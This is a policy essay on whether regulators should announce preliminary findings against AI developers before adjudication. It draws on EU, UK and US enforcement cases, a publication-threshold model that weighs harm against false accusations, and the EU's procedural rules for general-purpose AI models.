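# Should Regulators Publicise Preliminary Findings Against AI Models Before Adjudication?

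## What a preliminary finding is and how it can fail to stand

Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent both companies questions and was assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

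A preliminary finding is a regulator's provisional conclusion that a firm has broken a rule or that a product is dangerous. It comes before adjudication, which is a formal decision, by the regulator after a hearing or by a court, on whether the breach or danger is real. Early disclosure means naming the firm or model in public when the preliminary finding is made, or earlier. A regulator that suspects a product can disclose early so that people can protect themselves, or it can wait until the firm has answered and the case has been adjudicated.

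The problem is much older than AI. In *Adverse Publicity by Administrative Agencies*, Gellhorn surveyed American regulators in 1973 and found that most had never considered criteria for this kind of publicity. To show that such publicity can ruin a company, he cites the Food and Drug Administration's announcement that certain cans of Bon Vivant soup contained botulin, a deadly toxin. The agency was trying to save lives.

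### The stages of a case

Procedures vary from statute to statute, but a typical case runs roughly like this.

| Stage | What the regulator has in hand | What it could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint or test result | An allegation, or a single measurement | A general warning about a type of product |
| Request for information | Its own questions | That it has asked, whom, and about what |
| Opening of proceedings | Enough suspicion to justify a formal case | The firm's name and the rules at issue |
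| Preliminary finding | A reasoned case, without the firm's full defence | The provisional conclusion, with some or all of the evidence |
| Firm's reply | The defence, often with new documents or a changed product | That the reply has arrived, or a summary of it |
| Decision | Both sides of the argument | The ruling, the reasons and any penalty |
| Appeal | A ruling that a court may overturn | That the firm is contesting it, and later the result |

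The stages in the middle rows can take a long time. In spring 2023, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, informally asked Snap for its assessment of the privacy risks of My AI, a chatbot inside the messaging app Snapchat. Snap declined to share it at that stage. The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) sets out what followed. The ICO sent a formal demand on 19 May, told Snap on 23 June that it was under investigation, and issued a preliminary enforcement notice on 6 October. Snap answered in writing on 3 November, sent a rewritten risk assessment on 22 November and argued its case at a hearing on 14 December. The ICO had announced its provisional view in October, so that view was public for seven and a half months before the final decision, dated 21 May 2024.

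Bigger cases take longer. The European Commission opened proceedings against Meta in May 2024 under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. It took almost 26 months to reach its preliminary view that Instagram and Facebook are addictive by design, and Meta's chance to reply began only then (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026).

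Other cases end before the regulator reaches any finding. After a civil society complaint, the Commission sent LinkedIn a request for information about advertising that targeted people by sensitive data. LinkedIn announced changes in response to the request alone, the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2024) reports. The Commission might have got the same result if it had kept the request secret, but it's hard to know.

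A regulator can also announce some stages of a case and decline to comment between them. The Commission announces the opening of DSA proceedings and its preliminary findings. But when a member of the European Parliament asked about cases in progress, Virkkunen (2025) answered for the Commission in *Parliamentary question* that it could not comment on the findings of ongoing investigations.

### Four statements that news reports run together

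A headline of the form "regulator targets AI firm" could rest on any of these:

- "We are asking questions." The regulator wants information. It may have a specific suspicion, or it may have sent the same letter to every large developer. A reader learns almost nothing about the product.
- "We have opened a case." The regulator suspects enough to proceed formally. Opening is also a way of unlocking powers. When the Commission opened its first DSA case, against the platform X in December 2023, the step allowed it to order interim measures or accept binding promises from X, and it said that opening "does not prejudge its outcome", as SCL's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act* records.
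- "We provisionally find a breach." The regulator has examined evidence and taken a view, which the firm can still contest. X reached this point in July 2024, when European Commission's *Commission sends preliminary findings to X* (2024) explained that X could now inspect the file and reply.
- "This product is dangerous, stop using it." Here the regulator is talking to users, about the product, and whether anyone broke a rule is beside the point. The soup announcement was of this kind. It can come at any stage, including before a case exists.

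Reporters can blur the difference between a request for information and an investigation. In October 2026, the headline of *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating two AI developers, although officials had confirmed only requests for information.

Regulators themselves sometimes blur the difference between preliminary and final findings. In *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023), the ICO warned readers not to conclude that Snap had breached the law, but then described "a worrying failure by Snap" to assess the risks to children. In its announcement about Meta, the Commission similarly stated flatly that the company "disregarded available information" about minors' use of the apps at night and set out the design changes Meta needs to make, then added in a single sentence that the findings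 do not prejudge the outcome. These disclaimers are accurate, but they are easy to miss next to sentences that read like final findings.

### Legal findings and technical findings

The Snap case also shows how easily a reader can mistake a finding about paperwork for a safety warning. The ICO provisionally found that Snap had not properly assessed the risks of My AI before launch, but it had not found that the chatbot had hurt anyone. The notice proposed to make Snap stop processing UK users' data for My AI until it produced an adequate assessment. A parent who heard that a regulator might halt a chatbot over risks to children could reasonably have thought the regulator had found it dangerous.

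A finding can be legal, meaning that a firm breached a duty, or technical, meaning that a product does or could do something harmful. Technical findings about AI usually come from model evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. The worrying result is a dangerous capability, such as skill at cyberattacks. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets enforcement rules for the EU's AI Act, covers model evaluations in one chapter and proceedings for fines in another.

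Neither a finding of danger nor a finding of breach implies the other. If a test suggests that a model can break into hospital networks, and its developer ran every legally required check and reported the result, the model is dangerous but nobody has breached anything. By contrast, a developer that files a mandatory document a month late for a model that writes recipes has committed a breach that harms no one.

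Legal and technical findings also fail for different reasons. A firm can defeat a legal finding by showing that the duty applied to another company or that the regulator missed a deadline. Neither argument concerns what the model can do. To defeat a technical finding, the firm has to show that the test was flawed, for example because the evaluators gave the model help that ordinary users lack or misread its output. The firm often knows things about its model that the evaluators don't, which is a reason to hear from the firm before publishing. But someone deciding whether to keep using the model needs the technical finding, which a court may never examine.

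### How a finding fails to stand

A preliminary finding can fall in at least five ways, and the same is true of a final decision on appeal.

A preliminary finding can be wrong on the facts. The ICO provisionally found that Snap should have consulted it before launching My AI, because Snap's own assessments rated the remaining risk to users aged 13 to 17 as high. Snap replied that the true rating was medium. A senior executive said in a signed witness statement that someone had recorded the wrong rating in the first version and nobody had noticed as it was copied into the next three. The ICO remarked on inconsistencies in Snap's account, and on how such an important error had survived four versions of a process that Snap called rigorous, but it accepted the explanation and dropped the finding. It also dropped its provisional view that a British subsidiary shared responsibility for the data.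 Snap's defence changed the outcome, which is a reason to wait before publicising findings. However, the ICO had read the documents correctly, and if Snap's explanation is true, the mistake was Snap's.

A firm can fix the problem the regulator found. The ICO's other finding against Snap was that its risk assessment was inadequate, but the ICO accepted the version of 22 November 2023, almost nine months after the chatbot's launch. On closing the case, the ICO said its investigation had led Snap to carry out a more thorough review (ICO, 2024). Similarly, in 2024 Ireland's data protection regulator asked the High Court to stop X from training its Grok chatbot on European users' public posts. The proceedings ended when X agreed to suspend the practice permanently, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

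A finding may fail to stand because the wrong authority made it. Italy's data protection regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 over ChatGPT's handling of personal data, and the court in Rome annulled the decision in March 2026. The judge held that the case had belonged to the Irish regulator since February 2024, when OpenAI's Irish subsidiary was recognised as its European base. Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026) accepted the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal and did not rule on the other nine, so the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the law, as PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* points out. Days before the Rome ruling, a Luxembourg court annulled a €746 million privacy fine against Amazon because the regulator had not properly weighed fault and proportionality, though Cross-Border Data Forum notes that the court largely upheld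 the findings of breach.

A regulator can drop a case for lack of evidence. This is the most ambiguous ending, since the suspicion may have been false or merely impossible to prove with the documents and staff available. If the regulator gives no reasons, outsiders cannot tell which. Under the AI Act's procedure, the European Commission can also reopen a case if, for example, it closed it because of misleading information.

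Finally, a new government or a new head of the agency may lose interest. This is hard to document because an agency has little reason to announce it. After the Italian fine, no other European data protection authority issued a final decision about ChatGPT's launch period, although several had opened investigations in 2023. Cross-Border Data Forum wonders whether a deregulatory mood had influenced the authorities. But it also says that the transfer of cases to Ireland may have halted them, which seems at least as good an explanation.

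Only an error of fact shows that a warning was false. A case that collapses for lack of evidence gives only a weak reason to think so, and a ruling about jurisdiction or a change of policy doesn't show whether the warning was true. A cure usually suggests that the regulator had a point, but a firm that thinks itself innocent may still change a product to avoid two years of litigation. Counting every fallen finding as a false alarm therefore overstates how often regulators are wrong. Whatever the reason a finding fell, the firm may not win back customers who left after the announcement.

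### The main positions

Supporters of publishing by default want the regulator to announce each formal step as it takes it, much as the Commission does under the DSA. *When Should FCA Investigations Be Public?* (Rubens, 2025) lists the usual arguments from financial regulation, which are that publicity may prevent further harm to consumers, deters other firms, and replaces rumour with an official account. Secrecy is also futile once everyone knows about a case. Much depends on whether people understand that what the regulator calls provisional is not yet decided. If they treat every newly opened investigation as a conviction, the policy punishes firms that turn out to have done nothing wrong.

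That injury is the first reason for regulators to say nothing until they decide a case. According to Rubens, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority traditionally kept its investigations private because reputational damage can be severe and irreversible even when the regulator later drops the case. Confidentiality also encouraged firms to cooperate and prevented needless market swings. But silence delays disclosure. Under this rule, users would have heard nothing official about My AI until May 2024, and a developer may have replaced an AI model by the time a regulator decides the case about it.

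One compromise is for regulators to publicise preliminary findings only in exceptional circumstances. Gellhorn thought it was generally accepted that agencies should warn of serious and imminent harm, and that the difficulty was deciding when harm is serious or imminent enough to justify the risk. He also distinguished publicity that warns from publicity that punishes, and gave the second less weight when it doesn't inform anyone. That suggests asking what readers could do with the announcement. People warned about poisoned soup, for example, can throw away the can. A suspected dangerous capability in an AI model is a less clear case, because the harm could be enormous without being imminent, and the people at risk may not be the model's users.

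Regulators can also publish the risk without naming the firm. The US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking condemned cigarettes in general, and Gellhorn observes that such publicity puts no single firm at a competitive disadvantage and leaves a whole industry able to respond. Cigarette sales still fell sharply after the report. This approach also spreads the harm to firms whose products may be fine, and a user who learns that "some chatbots" have a fault doesn't know which one to avoid. The firms may not stay anonymous, either. In October 2026 the EU's technology commissioner spoke of information requests to AI developers without naming them, and, as Constantin recounts, the press supplied the names. So few companies build the most advanced models that a description of the problem can be enough to identify the firm.

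## Theory: when an early warning is worth the risk of error

A regulator with a preliminary finding is in much the same position as a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient before the diagnosis is certain. Treatment helps if the patient has the disease and does harm if not. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer worked out how probable the disease must be before treatment is worth the risk, and the same calculation applies to warnings.

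### The publication threshold

The model needs five quantities:

- p is the probability that the finding is right, meaning that the product really does the harm the regulator suspects.
- D is the number of months until adjudication.
- h is the harm per month if the finding is right.
- r is the share of that harm that a warning prevents.
- C is the loss if the finding is wrong. It includes the firm's undeserved loss and the loss to users who give up a sound product.

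Publishing a correct finding now prevents harm worth B = D × h × r. Publishing a wrong one costs C. The expected benefit is therefore p × B and the expected cost is (1 − p) × C, so the regulator should publish when

p × B > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (B + C).

The fraction on the right is the publication threshold. Publishing does more expected good than harm when the probability that the finding is correct is above this threshold. If B and C are equal, the threshold is 50%. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the medical version as 1 / (1 + B/H), where H is the harm of treating a healthy patient. This is the same formula with H in place of C.

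Suppose that a chatbot may be leaking users' conversations to strangers, that a false accusation would cost £5 million in total, and that a warning would prevent 30% of the harm from a leak.

| Case | D | h | B | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate harm until adjudication | 12 months | £1m | £3.6m | 58% |
| Moderate harm, but the firm fixes the fault after private notice | 2 months | £1m | £0.6m | 89% |
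| Severe harm until adjudication | 12 months | £100m | £360m | 1.4% |

With moderate harm, the regulator needs to be a little over 50% confident in its finding before warning the public. If a private letter would get the fault fixed in two months, a public warning can reduce only those two months of harm, and the regulator should be nearly certain before issuing one. This assumes that the firm cooperates. If the fault is still there after two months, ten months of harm remain and the threshold falls to 63%.

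When the harm is severe, the regulator should publish even if it thinks the finding is almost certainly wrong. This result depends heavily on h, which is very hard to estimate for a disaster that has never happened. If h is actually £10 million a month, the threshold is 12%. The other inputs are easier to estimate, at least roughly: p from enforcement records, the firm's part of C from share-price studies, and r from studies of warnings and recalls.

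Gellhorn similarly told agencies to weigh the need for publicity, the alternatives, the accuracy and likely effect of the information, and the unwarranted harm. His example of a warning with little effect is the Federal Trade Commission's announcement, several months into winter, that Zerex antifreeze might damage some car radiators. The agency did not expect drivers to drain and refill their radiators. When r is close to zero, so is B, and even a correct finding isn't worth publishing as a warning. Similarly, a warning would do little to protect medical history that someone has already typed into a chatbot that leaks data, though it could still stop them typing more.

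It is easy to put the wrong numbers into the formula. One mistake is to use the chance of winning the case as p, even though a case can fail for reasons unrelated to the product. Another is to count the same uncertainty twice, a problem Djulbegovic and colleagues describe in medicine. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model can help attackers, and estimates the monthly harm at £10 million after allowing for that 10%. The figure for h should be £100 million, because the formula multiplies it by p. Using £10 million makes the warning look a tenth as valuable as it is.

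### Waiting for better evidence

Besides publishing today or keeping quiet until adjudication, the regulator can wait a few weeks, look at more evidence and decide again. Waiting has some value because the regulator can still publish next month, but can't fully take back an accusation once it has made one. Economists call this kind of flexibility a real option. As *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) summarises the literature, a firm facing an irreversible investment should generally demand more than a positive expected return before it commits.

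If the regulator is 70% sure in the earlier case of moderate harm, it is above the 58% threshold, and publishing now has an expected value of 0.7 × £3.6m − 0.3 × £5m, or about £1 million. But if hearing the firm's side would take two months and settle whether the finding was right, the regulator could wait and publish only if it was. Publication would then prevent ten months of harm instead of twelve. The expected value of waiting is 0.7 × £3m, or £2.1 million, so the regulator should wait.

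In this example, the regulator should publish at once only if it is more than 89% sure. This threshold is the same as in the private-notice case because an immediate warning again gains only two months of protection. If the new evidence would help but not settle the question, the threshold is between 58% and 89%. If the harm is severe, a two-month wait for conclusive evidence raises the threshold from 1.4% to 7.7%, so the regulator would still publish many findings that it thinks are probably wrong.

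Pauker and Kassirer described a similar middle zone. They calculated two thresholds and recommended withholding treatment below the lower one, treating immediately above the upper one, and testing further in between. For a regulator, testing further might mean questioning the firm or evaluating the model a second time.

Harm can also be irreversible, which is a reason to act sooner. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) analyses the trade-off between acting early and waiting to learn more in climate policy, where carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries. Waiting can be best if scientists are learning quickly and the climate is changing slowly, but early action is better if they are learning slowly and a tipping point may be close. Open-weight AI models pose a similar problem because anyone can download their parameters, and nobody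 can recall the copies downloaded while a regulator waits. Waiting is less risky for a chatbot that runs on a firm's own servers, because the firm can alter it or switch it off at any time.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* repeats a warning from earlier work that a delay counts as an option only if there is a meaningful decision to make later. A regulator that shelves a file "until more is known", without planning a test or setting a date to review it, is just allowing the harm to continue.

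Some evidence appears only once people use the product. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) studies this problem for activities such as mergers, whose effects become clearer after they go ahead, when undoing them is costly. In the model in *Regulation with experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022), an activity should be withdrawn once enough bad news has accumulated. A regulator could likewise publish its preliminary findings once complaints about a chatbot reach a set level. But a warning drives users away, which cuts off the evidence that would have shown whether it was right.

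### False positives and false negatives

In competition law, this approach is called the error-cost framework. A false positive is a decision against harmless conduct, and a false negative is a decision to let harmful conduct continue. In the formula, C is the cost of a false positive and B is the part of a false negative's cost that a warning could have avoided.

The framework comes from *The Limits of Antitrust* (1984), in which Easterbrook argued that courts in competition cases should prefer false negatives to false positives. If a court wrongly condemns a useful business practice, the ruling becomes a precedent and every other firm has to give up the practice, perhaps for good. If it wrongly tolerates a monopoly, the monopolist's high prices attract competitors and the damage shrinks over time, though Easterbrook admitted that this could take a long while. *The Easterbrook Theorem* (2021)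 assumes that false positives do more harm and derives a standard of proof stricter than "more likely than not". In the publication formula, the threshold is likewise above 50% whenever C is larger than B.

The argument may be stronger for new technology. Manne and Wright (2010) argue in *Innovation and the Limits of Antitrust* that economists have tended to explain unfamiliar business practices as attempts at monopoly, and that courts have been similarly hostile, though a more benign explanation almost always followed. Manne and Wright conclude that false positives are both more likely and more harmful when the practice is an innovation. Nearly everything an AI regulator looks at is unfamiliar, so it could easily make the same mistake.

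Baker (2015), in *Taking the Error Out of Error Cost Analysis*, accepts the error cost framework but thinks conservatives who use it rely on bad assumptions. He argues that they overstate how common and how serious false positives are, and understate false negatives. Ocepek (2026), in *The Wealth Effects of the Abuse of Dominance Enforcement*, describes a similar disagreement between jurisdictions, with American enforcers more worried about false positives and European ones more worried about false negatives.

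Easterbrook's reasons don't apply well to early warnings about AI. A preliminary finding binds no other firm, and it lapses if the regulator drops it, although the firm may not win back the customers it lost. Markets correct high prices because buyers and competitors can see them, but users can't see that a chatbot is leaking their data. Tobacco is the standard example of a hidden danger that the market failed to correct. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recounts that tobacco companies concealed evidence of the health risks and that regulators settled for a single line of warning on the packet.

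Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, also cite tobacco and fossil fuels as industries that benefited from calls for more evidence before regulation. They warn that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks altogether. However, their main remedy is for governments to actively seek evidence, which is different from publishing findings based on weak evidence.

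*Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) presents a formal model of a regulator that cares more about consumers than about profits, and so tends to be too cautious. Under the efficient rules, the regulator can ban a product without proof when expected harm is large, but not when it is moderate. The threshold for publication follows the same pattern, but the paper deals with bans, and with products that firms can't easily modify, whereas a developer can often change an AI model in days.

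Their model also implies that, under the efficient rules, a firm has no incentive to investigate its own product before launch. When expected harm is not large, the regulator allows a product whose harm is unknown, so the only result of discovering the harm is a fine. One way to make firms investigate is to let the regulator ban products without proof even when expected harm is small. The threat of early disclosure might have a similar effect, since a firm that has tested its AI model properly can better answer an accusation.

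### Credibility, silence and rivals

A false alarm can make the next warning less credible. When the US Food and Drug Administration warned the public about Stokely-Van Camp's green beans, which turned out to be harmless, the mistake cost the company millions of dollars and, Gellhorn writes, damaged the agency's credibility. If a loss of trust is valued at £2 million, adding it to C raises the threshold for moderate harm from 58% to 66%.

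For severe harm the problem is much worse. A regulator that published every finding with a 1.4% chance of being right would issue about 72 false warnings for each correct one. People would stop listening, and r would fall sharply. A fall from 30% to 3% would raise the threshold to 12%. The 1.4% threshold can therefore justify an occasional warning about a possible catastrophe, but applying it every week would soon make it too low. Tornado warnings suggest that this danger is real. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* found that a one-standard-deviation rise in an area's false-alarm ratio increased expected deaths by 12% to 29%.

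Stating the probability alongside the warning may not help, although it should. In *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, a boy gives honest estimates, but the villagers treat each false alarm as a broken promise, and the wolf eats them on the third day. In the experiments in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* (Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee, 2026), people valued warning signals as if they did not distinguish false alarms from missed dangers. That is a mistake when one kind of error is 72 times as bad as the other.

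Officials know that audiences judge them this way. Across ten studies with 5,342 participants, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) found in *Crying wolf* that people were reluctant to warn about unlikely but large-scale risks because they feared blame if nothing happened. Regulators may therefore keep quiet in severe cases even when a warning is justified under the formula.

Accurate announcements can also lose their effect. Gellhorn suspected that American drivers ignored notices of car defects because the road safety agency issued so many and publicised trivial faults about as much as serious ones. Van Erp (2011) found that publishing sanctions in the Dutch capital market made the offences seem less serious and the regulator look powerless.

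Theorists disagree about what an agency does once people distrust it. *Warning Against Recurring Risks* (Alizamir, de Véricourt and Wang, 2020) finds that an agency with a poor reputation downplays threats, one with a high reputation sometimes exaggerates them, and only one in the middle tells everything it knows. *Optimal Credible Warnings* (Akakpo, Boucher and Boucher, 2018) finds nearly the opposite for floods, with low credibility leading the official to warn at lower probabilities. If the forecasts include unrealistic extremes, the official can get stuck issuing false alerts that nobody believes. In both models the agency has a reason to depart from the simple threshold, but the direction remains unsettled.

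Publicity can also set off a panic, in which people abandon a sound product or bank because they expect others to do so. *Panics and Early Warnings* (Basak and Zhou, 2025) shows that a prompt and reliable alert can prevent this. If people trust the authority to warn them in time, it is sensible for them to wait for the alert. For this to work, the regulator must have a known policy on when it issues alerts.

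Such a policy also lets users learn something from a regulator's silence. Suppose that one model in ten has a serious fault, and that a regulator finds and publishes 60% of faults without false alarms. A user who hears nothing about a model can reasonably lower their estimate of the chance of a fault from 10% to about 4%. But if the regulator publishes nothing before adjudication, the chance is still 10%, and a user who is reassured by the silence is mistaken. A similar problem arises in the model of misinformation in *Endogenous Attention and the Spread of False News (Extended Cut)* (2024), where partial fact-checking can leave more false stories in circulation than no fact-checking, because users become less careful.

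*Dynamic Evidence Disclosure* (Knoepfle and Salmi, 2024) offers the clearest theoretical case for issuing a warning immediately. People in the model choose when, if ever, to adopt a new technology, and each adoption may produce evidence about whether it is good or bad. The best policy is to publish bad news immediately and delay good news for a while. Bad news can prevent a mistaken adoption, whereas good news mostly affects when people adopt, and the prospect of hearing it tempts them to wait for others to go first. Under this policy, people are right to grow more confident when they hear nothing. However, all evidence in the model is conclusive, so bad news is never false and C never arises. The result is therefore a good argument against withholding a confirmed danger, but much less help in deciding whether to publish a finding that is 60% likely to be right.

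Publicity can damage the investigation, because the firm may stop cooperating or witnesses may adjust their stories. If publishing extends the moderate-harm case from 12 months to 15, the extra three months of harm reduce the benefit, B, from £3.6 million to £1.5 million and raise the threshold to 77%. A private notice can also tip off the firm, so it isn't always the safer choice. Gellhorn notes that agencies usually kept investigations confidential when they expected to bring a case, as grand juries do.

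C also depends on how the warning affects rivals. Suppose that the £5 million consists of £4 million in lost profit and £1 million in inconvenience to users, and that competitors pick up £3 million of the profit. Society as a whole then loses only £2 million, and the threshold for moderate harm drops from 58% to 36%. The prospect of such gains also gives rivals a motive to complain to the regulator. But rivals can lose too if the public blames the whole industry. Gellhorn thought it hard to justify the ruin of an entire cranberry crop on the evidence the Food and Drug Administration had in 1959.

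### Fairness to the accused

Few people would tell a wrongly accused firm that its loss hardly counts because a competitor gained. Many would say that the firm had a right to a hearing first, and that a regulator must respect this right even when ignoring it would do more good than harm overall. On this view, adding up B and C is the wrong way to decide.

Gellhorn makes the objection on legal grounds. Before an American agency issues a formal order against a firm, it normally has to give the firm notice and a chance to be heard. A press release can do as much damage without these protections, and a later court ruling in the firm's favour can't undo it. The formula departs furthest from this principle in the severe-harm case, where a regulator would name a firm even if it were 98% sure the firm was innocent.

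Giving extra weight to wrongful harm, much as Djulbegovic and colleagues let a patient do with the side effects of treatment, would not fix this in the severe case. Counting C double would raise the threshold for moderate harm from 58% to 74%, but the threshold for severe harm would rise only from 1.4% to 2.7%. Someone who believes in a right to a hearing will find 2.7% no more acceptable than 1.4%.

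But users have claims too. They did not agree to run a hidden risk, and often only the regulator can tell them about it. Gellhorn cites a 1941 government study of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. The study argued that once careful research had persuaded the commission that a firm was breaking the law, secrecy would let the fraud continue against the investors the law was meant to protect. A defender of the firm can answer that the regulator itself makes a false accusation, but only fails to prevent the harm to users. That distinction matters less when the legislature set up the regulator to protect those users. The 1941 argument also depends on the careful research, so it supports publication much better at 80% than at 2%.

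The two claims conflict less if the regulator talks about the product rather than the firm's guilt. A warning such as "Don't enter medical details into this chatbot while we check a possible leak" gives users most of what they need, and adding "This company has endangered its customers" gives them little they can act on. Gellhorn wanted agencies to describe their actions in neutral terms and to state prominently that a charge was tentative. He thought they should postpone damaging publicity until the firm had a chance to be heard, unless the public need was substantial. He also rejected the idea that a rich firm is a fairer target because it can absorb the loss, though a formula based only on total gains and losses might well support that idea.

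Some unfairness remains even with careful wording, since a firm that loses customers to a mistaken warning bears the loss from a precaution that benefited everyone else. Public money could compensate the firm. Gellhorn proposed that Congress change the law on claims against the government so that victims of adverse publicity could get compensation without needing a special act of Congress. This would make the agency think harder about false alarms, but it would also give the agency a new reason to stay silent if nobody could claim for the warnings it failed to give.

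## Law: what regulators may say before they decide

The law in the EU, the United States and Britain rarely makes a regulator wait for adjudication before speaking publicly about a case. Most of the rules concern smaller matters, such as which of a firm's secrets the regulator can reveal, how much notice the firm gets, and who pays if the announcement was wrong. The EU's procedure for AI models has detailed rules on secrets and the firm's defence, but none on announcements.

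### The EU's procedure for AI models

In July 2026 the European Commission adopted Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which governs its proceedings against providers of general-purpose AI models, the kind that can do many different tasks. A case can run like this:

1. The Commission tests the model. It can demand as much access as the provider's own employees have, and can make the provider switch off logs that would show what the testers did.
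2. It opens proceedings that may lead to a fine.
3. It sends the provider its preliminary findings. Only then can the provider ask to see the file.
4. The provider answers in writing. It has at least 21 days and up to 50 pages, plus annexes.
5. The Commission fines the provider or closes the case.

The draft gave providers as little as 14 days to answer. CCIA Europe, their trade association, asked for at least four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases, in its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026). The Commission settled on 21 days, which it can extend if the provider gives good reasons.

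If the Commission announced its preliminary findings on the day it sent them, the provider would have to answer journalists before anyone on its side had read the file. Even afterwards, the provider itself receives only the documents that the findings mention, with other people's secrets removed. The rest normally goes to a few outside lawyers and technical experts, who can't pass it on. The company's own engineers, who are probably the most likely to spot a flaw in a test, may therefore never see some of the evidence.

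The Commission can also act before it opens proceedings. Under Article 5(3), it can order urgent interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or certain other public interests. It needs only a prima facie finding of a breach, meaning that the evidence looks sufficient at first sight.

CCIA Europe wanted this power removed. It argued that the AI Act allows such orders only against AI systems, the products built on models, and that the Commission can't give itself more power through an implementing regulation. It also complained that the provider had no right to be heard first, and that an order against one model could disrupt many products that depend on it. The Commission kept the power, and Article 5(3) still gives providers no right to be heard first. A court may eventually have to decide whether the power is valid. An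 order to withdraw a popular model would amount to early disclosure even without a press release, because users would notice the model was gone.

Article 9 protects business secrets and other confidential information in the Commission's files. If the Commission decides that something isn't confidential, or that there is an overriding interest in disclosing it, it must tell the owner and allow a week for objections. If the owner objects, the Commission can still order disclosure, but it must notify the owner of that decision and then wait at least another week. The article doesn't specify who may then see the information. This procedure is probably mainly for letting one company see another's documents, though an "overriding interest" could plausibly include warning users about a serious fault.

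The AI Act has a broader confidentiality rule in Article 78, which binds everyone who helps apply the Act. It covers trade secrets, source code, and information whose release would harm an investigation or national security. A regulator might therefore have to withhold the details of a test showing how a model helps attackers. But Article 78(4) preserves the authorities' rights and obligations to issue warnings, so the rule can limit what a warning includes but doesn't prevent authorities from issuing one.

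Neither text specifies whether the Commission should announce that it has opened a case against a model provider or reached preliminary findings. Stating only that a named provider is under investigation need not reveal any secret from the file, so Article 9 would not obviously prevent it.

The closest guide is the Digital Services Act, under which the Commission announced its preliminary findings against X and Meta by press release. It had no duty to do so. Article 80 requires the Commission to publish its final decisions and name the companies, but does not cover preliminary findings. In competition cases, a 2004 regulation at least expressly allows the Commission to publicise the opening of proceedings, provided it informs the parties first. The AI regulation has no equivalent. The Commission will probably follow its Digital Services Act practice in AI cases, and the AI regulation gives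 providers little basis for stopping it.

### American agencies and the press release

In 1918 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, began issuing a press release with every new complaint, meaning the agency's own formal charge. In the 1960s a group of modelling and charm schools, which the FTC had charged in February 1967, tried to stop the practice. The court in *Federal Trade Commission v. Cinderella Career and Finishing Schools, Inc* had to decide whether the FTC could issue a factual news release while the case against the schools was pending.

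In 1968, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could issue press releases about suspected violations before deciding a case. No statute expressly gave the FTC this power, as Gellhorn explains, but the court inferred it from the agency's duty to protect the public and its power to publish information in the public interest. The court described the releases as a warning to the public. One judge agreed but urged the agency to use its discretion. American courts also summarily rejected the argument that automatic publicity denied firms due process, the constitutional right to fair treatment by the state.

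In a second case against the schools, the FTC's own hearing examiner concluded after a 16-day hearing with 52 witnesses that the charges should be dismissed, according to Quimbee's *Cinderella Career and Finishing Schools, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*. The agency's lawyers appealed to the five commissioners. While the appeal was pending, the chairman, Paul Rand Dixon, gave a speech that seemed to refer to the case. In 1970 the appeals court threw out the commissioners' decision because an observer could conclude that Dixon had already made up his mind. So the agency could announce its charges, but an official who would later judge the case could not talk as though the charges were proved. The same risk of appearing to prejudge a case exists wherever one body both investigates and decides, as the European Commission does under the AI Act.

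After the first Cinderella case, the FTC began to print a notice in a black-bordered box explaining that a complaint was not a ruling. Gellhorn found that a random selection of news stories only occasionally included the notice. Most newspapers did print the firm's denial. The Securities and Exchange Commission was more cautious and let firms state their case in writing before it issued a complaint, but it did not publish this procedure until 1972, after Gellhorn's interviews with its staff.

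Agencies could also use publicity to enforce rules they had no power to make. In 1971 the Cost of Living Council, which ran President Nixon's price controls, sent telegrams to six companies that had supposedly raised their dividends, and released the text to the press with fanfare. The Council had no legal authority over dividends. Two of the six had not declared an increase, and the admission of this mistake got much less attention than the accusation. All six agreed to cooperate or withdrew their increases within days. AI regulators may be similarly tempted where legislation is missing and developers depend on their reputations.

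Gellhorn wrote his study for the Administrative Conference of the United States, an official body that advises agencies on procedure. In June 1973 the conference adopted a recommendation, based on the study, that agencies write rules for adverse publicity. The federal health department did so in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Regulatory investigations and trial-type proceedings* (1976), which is still in force. The department may release damaging information about a named firm under investigation if there is a significant risk to health or safety, or of substantial economic harm, unless the public is told immediately. But if the firm could avoid the harm by stopping the practice at once, the department must, where feasible, give it the chance to do so instead of publicising the matter.

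This rule is close to the private-notice case in the calculation above, where a quick fix by the firm raised the publication threshold. It suits AI services that a developer can change overnight. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice and the developer disables the feature, a public accusation adds little protection for future users. It may still help people who have already followed the advice, who are easy to overlook when a rule is about stopping a practice. The rule doesn't help with open-weight models, because nobody can recall them once they are released.

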